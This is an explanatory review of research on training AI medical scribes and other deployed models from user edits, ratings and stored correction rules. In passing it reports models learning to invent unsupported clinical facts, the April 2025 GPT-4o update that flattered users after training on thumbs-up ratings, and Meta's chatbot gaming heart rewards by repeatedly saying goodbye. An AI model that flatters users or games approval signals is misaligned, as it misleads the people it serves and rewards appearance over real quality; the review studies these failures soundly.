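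Before training, the result was missing from every draft of this kind. Afterwards, it would be missing from 40%, and the other 60% would contain an invented number, which is harder to spot than a gap and more dangerous. A researcher studying recurrence who counted only omissions would conclude that the corrections had worked.

The vendor could avoid this by removing the added result from the note before training, or by giving the model the patient's laboratory results along with the transcript. In the second case, the model's input would contain the result, so training on the edit would then teach the model to copy it from the chart. Whether an edit is safe to train on therefore depends partly on what information the vendor gives the model.

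### Simulating edits to hospital summaries

Clinicians' real edits to AI drafts are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly synthetic dataset from 5,821 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified hospital records. They used three small, openly available models to draft the hospital course from the earlier notes in each admission. The models were Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with roughly 4, 7 and 8 billion weights.

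A much larger model, GPT-5.5, then simulated the clinician's edits to the draft. It first changed the draft's clinical content to match the summary that the patient's own clinician had written, then changed the style to match. The new facts therefore came from real clinicians, although a language model worked them into the draft. Nurse practitioners with experience of hospital medicine reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and found all of them reasonable. They judged that 21 matched the clinician's summary and that the other four did not change the clinical content.

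The simulated edits were much heavier than those clinicians make to an AI scribe's drafts. The edits lengthened Qwen's training drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, even though GPT-5.5 was told to keep the length about the same. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words. Real edits may therefore add fewer unsupported facts per note, and training on them may do less damage than the experiment suggests.

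GPT-5.5 also classified the edits, and the researchers used its labels to build two filtered versions of the training data. In one, they reversed every edit labelled ungrounded, deleting text the edit had added and restoring text it had removed. In the other, they also reversed those labelled personal. They then fine-tuned each small model separately on the unfiltered edits and on each filtered version.

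### More like a clinician's summary, but less accurate

The researchers measured agreement with clinicians' summaries using MEDCON, which scores how well the medical terms in two texts match, from 0 to 1. They used 100 admissions for this test and removed any claims in the clinicians' summaries that the earlier notes did not support, so that a model would get no credit for guessing them. They scored accuracy against the earlier notes from 1 to 5. The table gives the results of training on unfiltered edits.

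| Model | Agreement (MEDCON), before and after | Change | Accuracy (1–5), before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.229 to 0.359 | +0.130 | 2.32 to 2.14 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.253 to 0.380 | +0.127 | 3.39 to 1.94 | −1.45 |
| Llama | 0.290 to 0.363 | +0.073 | 2.92 to 1.95 | −0.97 |

All three models wrote summaries closer in content to the clinicians' but became less accurate. A vendor that compared drafts only with clinicians' notes would have measured an improvement without detecting the loss of accuracy.

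Every model also became less faithful to the earlier notes, on every measure, when trained on the clinicians' own summaries. Clinicians routinely write down things that are not in the records a model receives, so the models would become less faithful even if the simulated edits were perfectly realistic.

Filtering out ungrounded edits prevented most of the damage. In a further experiment with Qwen, the researchers varied the share of these edits that they removed:

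| Training data | Agreement (MEDCON) | Claims supported by earlier notes | Accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.253 | 90% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.9 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits removed | 0.382 | 78% | 2.2 |
| 50% removed | 0.372 | 81% | 2.4 |
| 75% removed | 0.376 | 83% | 2.7 |
| 100% removed | 0.371 | 88% | 3.3 |

Removing every edit labelled ungrounded from the training data kept over 90% of the gain in agreement and returned accuracy almost to its level before training. Gemma's accuracy after the filtered training was about 3.2, higher than before any training.

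Jeong and colleagues take the gradual improvement as a sign that an imperfect filter is still worth using. That is fair, but removing the last quarter of the ungrounded edits produces over 40% of the recovery in accuracy. A filter that misses a quarter of them would therefore fail to restore much of the lost accuracy, at least for this model.

When the filter used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5 to classify the edits, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to about 2.9. The two classifiers agreed on whether to keep or reverse about 82% of the edits they had both identified. GPT-5.5 had also written the simulated edits, which may have made them easier for it to classify than a clinician's edits would be. A real scribe's filter might therefore perform more like the one that used Claude.

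### What the experts found

Nurse practitioners compared summaries for 10 admissions, and three judged each comparison. They considered only how well the earlier notes supported each summary, and didn't know which model had written it. The table compares each trained model's summaries with those from before training.

| Training data | Better supported | About equal | Worse supported |
|---|---|---|---|
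| All edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits removed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Like the automatic scores, these judgments indicate that unfiltered edits cause harm, but they cover only ten admissions, so the 95% interval for the share that got worse is wide, from about 44% to 97%. The sample is also too small to show whether removing personal edits helps or hurts.

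A better reason to doubt the filter for personal edits is that the classifier agreed with experts on only 52% of edits when separating global from personal ones. Agreement was 75% for clinical content and about 78% for grounding. The researchers chose a sample that the classifier had split almost evenly between global and personal, so random guessing would have done about as well. A vendor that used this filter would probably discard many useful corrections and keep many edits that reflect personal taste. It might do better to ask clinicians which of their edits are preferences, which could still be useful as stored instructions for those clinicians.

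### When the filter restores an error

Filtering could sometimes make a scribe worse. Suppose the transcript and the draft both contain "Olympic", the clinician corrects the draft to "Ozempic", and the classifier labels the change as unsupported by the transcript. The filter then puts "Olympic" back into the note. Training on that note would reward the language model for writing the word the clinician had removed.

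Jeong and colleagues did not face this problem because their models worked from written hospital notes, not transcribed speech. A vendor could avoid it by leaving the disputed words out of the training calculation, so that the model learns neither version.

The researchers acknowledge that their results cover only one type of document and that their simulation may not fully capture how clinicians edit. They also note that some of the clinicians' facts may look ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks the notes that would support them.

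Five of the six authors list Abridge as an affiliation, two of them as former interns. The sixth, Zachary Lipton, acknowledges Abridge's funding for his laboratory. The company stands to gain from a safe way to train on its users' edits, though the experiment found that the obvious way backfires. The data from the 30,000 visits are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the 45% estimate.

### Training on real edits in 2023

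The main earlier experiment used real edits, also from Abridge. For *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023), Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj collected 215 notes that the company's software had drafted for 10 physicians. Physicians and human scribes had edited the notes during their normal work. The researchers trained on 70 of the notes, ten from each of seven physicians, and kept the rest for evaluation. Schloss and Selvaraj worked at Abridge, and Yao was an intern there.

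Ordinary fine-tuning on an edited note teaches a model to predict the final text. It doesn't tell the model which words in the draft were wrong. Yao and colleagues supplied this information by lining up each draft with its edited version, word by word. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to a word, their method uses two kinds of loss:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the clinician kept or added the word} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if the clinician removed it} \end{cases}$$

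For example, if the model gives "Olympic" a probability of 0.9 and the clinician deletes it, the loss is 2.3. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.1. Training therefore makes the model less likely to produce the deleted word, as well as more likely to produce its replacement.

The method scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on word overlap with the edited notes, at 58.4 out of 100 compared with 57.8. Adding some of the model's original training data raised the score to 60.4 and helped the model retain what it had learned earlier. The scores don't show how much better the trained model was than the original, because the researchers considered it unfair to score the original model against edited copies of its own drafts. GPT-4 rated the new method's notes better than the original model's, but privacy restrictions prevented people from judging them.

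Yao and colleagues could not tell whether a clinician had changed a word because it was wrong or out of personal preference, and they trained on both kinds of edit. They wrote that future systems should separate the two. They also did not filter out edits that added facts from outside the conversation, a limitation that Jeong and colleagues point out.

### The closest thing to a recurrence test

Yao and colleagues assumed that users can accept some mistakes but "can't tolerate machines making the same mistake, again and again". They designed a measure called SAGE to check for such repetition. It counts the words in a trained model's new draft that the clinician had removed from the original draft. It also counts the words that the clinician had added or kept. A separate version counts medical concepts instead of words.

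The table shows the results relative to ordinary fine-tuning on the edited notes.

| Training method | Words clinicians had removed | Words clinicians had added | Removed medical concepts | Added medical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for removed words only | −17% | −18% | −11% | −5% |
| Penalty combined with ordinary fine-tuning | −5% | −7% | −1% | +7% |

The penalty alone made the model less likely to repeat what clinicians had removed, but also less likely to write what they had added. When the researchers combined the penalty with ordinary fine-tuning, the removed medical concepts reappeared almost as often as with fine-tuning alone. Medical concepts are the more relevant measure for errors such as a wrong drug, so the safety benefit looks small.

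The paper gives these results only as ratios, so we don't know how often removed words actually came back. For example, the combined method would bring back about 19 of every 100 removed words if ordinary fine-tuning brought back 20, but about 76 if ordinary fine-tuning brought back 80.

SAGE also doesn't follow a correction from one note to the next. The researchers trained on one set of notes and looked for the removed words in another. Some errors in the evaluation notes may have matched errors corrected in the training notes, and others may have been new, but the researchers didn't separate them. They also chose the training notes at random, so some evaluation notes probably came from earlier visits than some training notes. The test therefore measures whether training on some edits reduces the need for similar edits in other notes. That is related to whether corrected errors recur, but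 it is easier to achieve by improving the drafts in general.

### Artificial errors and missing transcripts

Real edits are scarce, so other researchers have tried to create synthetic ones. In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT worsen clinicians' discharge instructions from MIMIC-III by leaving out important facts or adding unnecessary ones. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train two models to prefer the original text to the worsened version.

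DPO improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Factuality ratings by GPT-4 rose from 6.35 to 6.65 for Llama 2 and from 5.09 to 5.49 for the older GPT-2, on a test set of only 128 summaries. Medical students also ranked the DPO versions higher for factual accuracy. But the students often disagreed about whether ChatGPT's changes had introduced errors. Mishra and colleagues conclude that most had, although in one of their breakdowns only 39% had.

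A follow-up, *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), also had GPT models repair flawed summaries, which is closer to what a clinician does. Llama 2's factuality improved by 1.35% with DPO and by 2.04% with the word-by-word method that Yao and colleagues had developed. They had also found DPO less effective on real edits. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because DPO treats the whole draft as the worse version, even though clinicians had changed only about 6% of the text, so most of what it discourages was fine.

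Artificial errors are useful for comparing training methods, but they provide little evidence about whether a model repeats errors after they are corrected, because the model being trained may never have made the errors that ChatGPT inserted.

More recent work has returned to real edits. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a scribe for telehealth clinicians that doesn't retain transcripts, so the researchers used only pairs of drafts and clinician-edited notes to train a small model, BART, to revise drafts. In a trial on the history of the patient's current illness, the model shortened the section by 17%, apparently by removing repetition. The researchers had not yet tested whether clinicians preferred the result.

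A model like this could learn to fix a recurring misspelling, which was one of its intended uses. But many useful corrections, such as restoring omissions, are unsafe to train on without the transcripts. If a patient said she had no allergies and the draft left this out, a model with the transcript could find the answer there. BART receives only the draft, which contains no basis for the clinician's addition, so training on that addition would encourage the model to guess.

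### Following one correction through training

All of these experiments compare average results after a single round of training, and the average can improve even if the model keeps repeating a particular error. GPT-5.5's classifier identified 122,516 atomic edits to Gemma's drafts in Jeong and colleagues' data. One clinician's correction of one drug name would be a tiny part of a training set that size, and MEDCON could rise by just as much whether or not the model learned the name.

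Researchers could test this with existing methods. Jeong and colleagues built software that reverses selected edits before training, and it could reverse a particular kind of correction as easily as it reverses ungrounded edits. Researchers could, for example, select edits that replace "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" where the earlier notes name the drug. They would train one copy of a model with those corrections and another without them, keeping everything else the same. They would then give both copies new admissions in which the notes mention vancomycin, and count how often each copy writes only "antibiotics". The difference would be the effect of the corrections on recurrence. They could also vary the number of these corrections in the training data to estimate how many clinicians have to fix an error before a model stops making it.

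A second round of training would show whether the improvement lasts. Clinicians would edit the new model's drafts, which should contain fewer of the old errors and perhaps some new ones, and the researchers would train the model on those edits too. If an old error no longer appears in the drafts, the new edits won't include corrections of it, and the model might gradually start making it again. The vendor could guard against this by keeping the original corrections in the training data.

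Switching models is harder to plan for. Yao and colleagues provide a little evidence from training a larger model on edits to a smaller model's drafts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the larger model's word overlap with the edited notes from 40.5 to 64.3. Much of that gain may have come from learning to write like the smaller model, since clinicians had left most of its text unchanged. Adding the penalty for removed words had raised the smaller model's score, but it lowered the larger model's slightly, to 63.5. The penalty may have been less useful because it targeted the smaller model's mistakes, some of which the larger model would not have made.

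Jeong and colleagues avoided this mismatch by simulating separate edits for each of their three models. A vendor that replaces its model can't ask clinicians to edit years of old notes again, though it could still train the new model on the old final notes.

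## Experiments that store corrections and supply them again

Stored corrections are added to a model's context and do not change its weights. Researchers have tested them mainly with simulated users who edit summaries and emails. In an early experiment, saved rules cut editing by about a third in one task and almost three-quarters in the other, but applying a single rule to every document could leave more to edit than using no rule.

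### From an edit to a rule and back

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out the whole cycle in a method called CIPHER. When a user asks for a draft, the software takes these steps:

1. It converts the source document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the most similar earlier documents. Gao and colleagues tried retrieving one and five.
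2. It collects the rules saved with those documents. If there are several, a language model condenses them into one short phrase.
3. It adds the phrase to the context, and the model writes the draft.
4. After the user edits the draft, the software measures the edit distance between the two versions.
5. If the distance is above a set threshold, the software asks a language model what preference would explain the edits, and saves the answer with the document's vector. If the distance is below the threshold, it saves the rule it has just used.

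The software measures similarity by the angle between two vectors, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a scribe, the document would be the transcript of a visit.

Gao and colleagues preferred saved rules to fine-tuning because a separate model for each user would be expensive, and retraining could invalidate the safety testing a model passed before release. Users can also read a rule and correct it.

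CIPHER would need changes before it could handle a correction like "Ozempic". Its prompt covers the user's preference "in terms of writing style and formatting", which leaves no obvious place for a misheard drug name. Replacing "Olympic" with "Ozempic" is also such a small edit that it could easily fall below the threshold, in which case the software would count the draft as a success and save the rule it already had. A scribe would have to examine every edit to clinical content, however short.

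### What the simulated users still had to edit

Gao and colleagues ran 200 rounds of each task. The summary task used five kinds of document and the email task used four, each with its own hidden preference. For example, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. GPT-4 wrote the drafts without being told the kind of document. It also played the user, first judging whether each draft suited the hidden preference and then editing only those that did not. Without that first step, it edited every draft, even the suitable ones.

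The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). All the methods that search for similar documents measured similarity with the same software and retrieved five documents.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One rule for everything, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One rule for everything, updated after each edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
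| Similar past edits supplied as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference supplied each time | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing from about 241 tokens per summary to 165. Supplying the true preference reduced it to 33, so CIPHER achieved a little over a third of that reduction. It did better on emails, where a version with different similarity software cut total editing to 8,391 tokens, 73% less than with no learning.

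A single rule for all summaries increased editing by 20–35%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the rule pushed the model towards a style that suited some documents but not others. A clinician could have the same problem if a scribe learned from her follow-up visits to write short notes and then shortened her notes on new patients too.

Some wrong rules also lasted. For summaries of research papers, the user wanted the style of a tweet, with simple English and emojis. The rules that Gao and colleagues sampled from rounds 20, 111 and 193 all included emojis, but also bullet points, which were not part of the preference. Saving a rule again after every lightly edited draft may help such errors persist, because a user may leave something in a draft without wanting it.

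Three people also edited a mixed set of 20 summaries according to preferences they had been given. They changed an average of 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in those written with the true preference. This is a useful but very small check on the simulation, and the preferences were not the editors' own. Jeong and colleagues point out that the edits in the main experiment were entirely simulated and did not draw on how people edit in practice. GPT-4 applied the same preferences for 200 rounds, and its edits were not affected by fatigue or time pressure.

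### When users fix only part of a draft

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, adapted the same tasks to ask what happens when users leave some faults alone. Instead of storing rules, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on edits from two kinds of simulated user. A "strong" user edited the draft to meet all its preferences for that kind of document, while a "weak" user picked only some of them to apply each time. The same ideal draft would have satisfied both. The researchers then tested each model for 200 rounds with a strong user.

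The table gives the results for summaries, as edit distance divided by the length of the draft. A lower number means less editing.

| Training method | Trained on a strong user's edits | Trained on a weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO, which favours the edited text over the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 |

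Ordinary fine-tuning on the weak user's edits achieved almost nothing. It treats the edited text as the target, including the faults the user did not fix. DPO only requires the edited version to be better than the draft, so it can learn from a partial improvement. But DPO did worse than no training when the edits were thorough. Models trained with it also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Combining the two methods worked well for summaries. For emails, it barely helped when the edits came from the weak user, and DPO alone did best.

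Clinicians probably resemble the weak user more than the strong one, because they miss some errors and have no time to fix others.

Misra and colleagues also trained several models and let the software choose between them during the test, based on how much the user edited. This gave the smallest worst-case shortfall across the four settings. This approach would be risky for a scribe, because the software would favour a model whose errors clinicians overlook.

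The amount of data also matters. Misra and colleagues used 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails, whereas CIPHER reduced editing within 200 rounds. The experiments used different models, so the results are not directly comparable. But a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would need about four working years to produce 20,000 notes. Saved rules are therefore more realistic for learning one person's corrections, while fine-tuning is better suited to corrections from many people.

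### Which rule does the edit support?

Suppose a clinician says she has a low suspicion for lupus, an autoimmune disease, in a patient with sore joints, but will order a blood test. The draft note has "no lupus", and she changes it to "low suspicion for lupus". The software could save either of two rules that fully fit this edit. One covers only lupus: "write 'low suspicion for lupus', not 'no lupus'". The other covers all unconfirmed diagnoses: "write 'low suspicion for' before any diagnosis that is not confirmed".

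The table shows what could happen at later visits. The drafts are invented and assume that the model applies each rule literally.

| What the clinician says later | Draft with the lupus rule | Draft with the rule for unconfirmed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| "A clot is unlikely, but we'll do a scan" | "No clot": the old error in a new place | "Low suspicion for clot": right |
| "I'm worried about giant cell arteritis, so start steroids today" | "Concern for giant cell arteritis": right | "Low suspicion for giant cell arteritis": dangerously wrong |
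| "The tests have ruled out lupus" | "Low suspicion for lupus": wrong | "Lupus ruled out": right |
| "Your lupus is well controlled" | "Low suspicion for lupus": wrong | "Lupus, well controlled": right |

Giant cell arteritis inflames the arteries and can cause blindness if doctors delay treatment, so the broad rule's single failure may be the worst in the table. A better rule, "keep the degree of certainty that the clinician expresses", gives the right draft in all four cases, but one edit isn't enough evidence to choose it over the other rules.

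More edits would help the software choose between the possible rules. If the clinician later changes "no clot" to "clot unlikely", the rule about lupus can't explain that change. The software could also test each rule on her earlier visits, if the vendor has kept the transcripts, and see which one brings the drafts closest to her signed notes. The simplest solution is to ask her whether she wants the change only for lupus or whenever a diagnosis is uncertain. Answering takes a few seconds, which is reasonable for a rule that could affect hundreds of notes.

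The choice of rule also affects how a researcher would score the correction. Suppose 100 later visits involve an uncertain diagnosis, and three of those concern lupus. With the narrow rule, the scribe might repeat "no lupus" at none of the three, a recurrence rate of zero. But if the researcher counts every false certainty as the same error, the scribe could still make it at any of the other 97 visits.

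Gao and colleagues examined CIPHER's summaries and found that its most common failure was inferring the wrong rule. The inferred rules often left out part of the preference, such as brevity or writing in the second person. Condensing several rules lost more detail. When some of the retrieved rules included "second-person narrative" and others only "narrative", the condensed version often dropped the second person. Similarly, an AI scribe might condense a precise rule about doubtful diagnoses into "use cautious language" and then hedge a diagnosis that the clinician had stated firmly.

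### Finding the right rule

A correct rule doesn't help if the software doesn't retrieve it. For summaries, about 76% of the documents CIPHER retrieved were of the same kind as the new one, compared with about 20% by chance. For emails, the figure was about 25%, the same as random selection among four kinds.

That is hard to reconcile with CIPHER's large improvement on emails. The preferences for different kinds of email overlapped somewhat. Several favoured short or clear writing, so a rule from the wrong kind may still have helped. But if that fully explained the improvement, a single rule for all emails should have done nearly as well, and it did much worse. The paper doesn't resolve this. A fall in editing evidently isn't enough to tell whether the retrieval step worked.

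Retrieving five documents and keeping only the most common preferences protects against one bad match, but it can also discard a good rule that the other four documents don't contain. For example, a correction to a rare drug's name might appear in only one of the five, and the condensed phrase would probably leave it out.

Searching for similar visits is a poor way to find that correction. A patient who takes Ozempic may come in with a sore knee, and the transcript will look nothing like the one from the diabetes visit where the clinician fixed the name. It would work better if the software saved the correction under the misheard word, "Olympic", and retrieved it whenever that word appears near talk of medicines. A rule about expressing doubt is relevant to most visits, so the software could include it every time.

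More elaborate memory systems don't reliably solve the problem. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether systems could use feedback on earlier tasks to do better on new ones. It used 11 public datasets of general, legal and academic tasks in two languages. A language model simulated user feedback on four-fifths of the tasks, and the researchers tested the systems on the rest, so a system could not succeed by repeating a corrected answer.

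One study compared three purpose-built memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, with plain search over past conversations. All used the same small language model, Qwen3-8B, in the main tests. None of the three consistently did better than plain search. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model without memory did better than every system with memory. Some systems were slow. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds to store each case.

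Ai and colleagues think the memory systems did poorly because their designers built them to remember facts. A system can use a record that a user lives in Leeds directly to answer a later question. Feedback that an answer sounded too certain has to be turned into guidance for writing the next one, but the systems stored both in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark measures only the final result, so it can't show whether a system drew the wrong lesson from feedback, failed to retrieve the right one or retrieved it but didn't apply it. It also reports average performance on new tasks, not how often a particular corrected error returned.

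### Following the rule

A model may not follow the right rule even when it is in the model's context. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied this in long conversations. In one example, a simulated user says they dislike jazz, talks about other things, then asks for advice on visiting New Orleans. The model fails if it recommends jazz clubs. The benchmark, PrefEval, has 1,000 preference-question pairs, with each preference expressed in three ways. The researchers used another language model to judge the answers and found errors in 5% of the 200 judgments they checked by hand.

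The table shows how often three models respected a user's preference when the user asked about restaurants while travelling. A "reminder" is one added sentence that asks the model to consider what the user said earlier.

| Model | 10 turns later | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns later | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
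| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Ten turns came to about 3,000 tokens, which is shorter than the transcripts of many clinical visits. However, a scribe's software can place a saved rule next to the instruction to write the note, so the rule wouldn't be far back in the model's input. The results with a reminder over 10 turns are therefore probably the closer comparison to a scribe.

These models date from 2024, so the table is not a measure of current ones. Even then, o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, followed almost every preference when reminded. Without a reminder, models failed mostly by answering as though the user had never stated a preference. Reminders and other aids reduced that failure but exposed another, where the answer restated the preference and then broke it. Sometimes a model invented a preference instead. Developers would need different fixes for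 these failures, since better retrieval can't help a model that has already restated the preference.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on most of their topics, and it became much better at following preferences on the topics left out of training. A scribe vendor could likewise train one model to follow saved rules in general and store each clinician's rules as text.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested models under conditions that should have made corrections easy to use. A model attempted a problem, and if its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had been given the correct answer, explained the mistake. The first model could make up to 10 attempts and saw all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The nine tasks included mathematics, science and general knowledge. Accuracy rose mostly in the first two to four attempts, then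 levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback.

The researchers sorted the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after 10 attempts. In 62.8–100% of them, depending on the task and on whether the model used extended reasoning, the feedback was clear but the model failed to use it. These percentages are of the remaining errors, which can be few. The models' confidence and their familiarity with a subject did not explain the failures. Making a model discard answers it had already tried reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

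A clinician's correction is usually much easier to follow than the explanations in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which hid the final answer and left the model to work it out. A saved rule can state the exact words to use, such as "Write 'Ozempic'". The experiment is a better guide to corrections that require judgement. For example, to follow the rule "keep the clinician's degree of certainty", the model has to decide how certain she sounded.

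More recent results are better but not perfect. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that two models made with and without feedback on a flawed response. The table shows how often the revisions fixed the problem.

| Model and data | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, artificial flaws | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, artificial flaws | 42.7% | 77.9% |
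| Larger model, more natural cases | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, more natural cases | 26% | 53% |

Even with feedback on the problem, the larger model failed in about one in nine natural cases. The smaller one failed in almost half, which matters if a vendor chooses a small model to save money. In both this experiment and the one by Jiang and colleagues, models revised a response that had just been criticised. A scribe has to apply the correction to a different patient, perhaps weeks later, so these results don't measure how often corrected errors recur.

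### Rules that conflict or go out of date

As a store of rules grows with use, some of them will eventually contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding an earlier preference that contradicted the one they were testing. Models followed the tested preference more often when the earlier one contradicted it than when the earlier one was unrelated. Adding unrelated preferences also helped, compared with having only one preference. The researchers suggest that having several preferences draws the model's attention to what the user wants.

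This is encouraging, but the models' input showed which preference came last. CIPHER retrieves rules by similarity and doesn't favour recent ones. Suppose a clinician has 40 saved entries that prefer one term, then changes her mind. If all the entries are equally similar to the next visit and the software retrieves five, the new term will probably be in the minority until it also has 40 entries. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can change, but their simulated user's preferences never did. Dating each rule and using the newest when rules conflict would fix the simplest cases.

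Medical terms also change. In 2023, specialist societies renamed non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, so a rule based on a clinician's earlier correction could now put the outdated name back into her drafts. Giving rules an expiry date, or occasionally asking clinicians to confirm old ones, would limit this.

A rule can also go out of date when the vendor changes the model. If the old model often dropped "possibly", a clinician might save the instruction "be more cautious about diagnoses". A new model that already keeps her wording could follow the same instruction and start hedging diagnoses that she had confirmed. Gao and colleagues used the same model throughout, so their results don't show how well saved rules work after an update. Redrafting notes from old visits with the new model, with and without each rule, would show which rules to remove.

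A saved rule can conflict with what the clinician says during the current visit, as well as with another rule. For example, if the clinician says a patient's lupus is well controlled, the rule "write 'low suspicion for lupus'" contradicts that. The instructions to the model should give the current visit priority over any saved rule, though the model may not always follow them.

### Testing the steps on clinical notes

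Experiments by Gao, Misra, Ai, Zhao and their colleagues show that a saved preference can change later drafts. None of the experiments used clinical notes or clinicians' edits, so they don't estimate how often a saved clinical correction would work.

A test of AI scribes could measure each step separately by extending Gao and colleagues' comparison with the true preference. Researchers would have the scribe draft notes from recordings of acted visits under four conditions. The numbers here are invented.

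| What the scribe has | Returns of the error per 100 opportunities |
|---|---|
| No saved rule | 40 |
| A rule the software infers and retrieves | 25 |
| A rule a clinician writes and the software retrieves | 15 |
| A rule a clinician writes, placed in every context | 5 |

In this example, the model fails to follow a correct rule five times in 100. Retrieval failures cause another 10 errors to return, and inference failures cause 10 more. The vendor should therefore work on those two steps before paying for a model that follows instructions better. If the last row were 20 instead, even perfect inference and retrieval would leave half of the original errors.

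Vendors whose products already accept standing instructions could run most of this comparison now. The recordings should include visits where the rule must not apply, such as a visit by a patient with confirmed lupus. Otherwise a scribe that wrote "low suspicion" before every diagnosis would get a perfect score.

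## What feedback has done to deployed language models outside medicine

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants have trained new versions of their models on how users responded to earlier ones, and several have published results. They usually compare versions in A/B tests, which randomly assign some users to the new model and others to the existing one. These tests show that feedback can change a released model within hours or days, though not always as the company intended. Most of the tests are short, and none follows one person's correction.

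### Ratings and flattery in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal scores a model's responses, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

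Along with the ratings, OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, so we don't know how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

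OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The users in its A/B test liked the new model, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The behaviour lasted only a few days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version also removes any improvements in the update, so if a scribe vendor withdrew a faulty update, clinicians could lose the corrections it contained.

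### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta ran a cleaner test of what ratings do. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about one in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward.

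| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users, so the feedback almost certainly caused the increase in hearts. The 28% increase is only about 280 extra hearts per million replies. A separate scoring model, not users, measured the loss of helpfulness.

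A model can earn more approval without giving better answers. People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained hardest on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues do not report how long the increase in hearts lasted.

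### What coding assistants learned from rejection

A programmer's decision to accept or reject suggested code is closer to a clinician's edit than a heart is. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next change. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on these decisions. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

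$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor's Tab model does best when it makes a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor handles more than 400 million Tab requests a day and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, the total number of accepted suggestions would have stayed about the same. The improvement came mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Withholding a suggestion does little harm in a code editor, but a clinical note that leaves out an allergy is incomplete.

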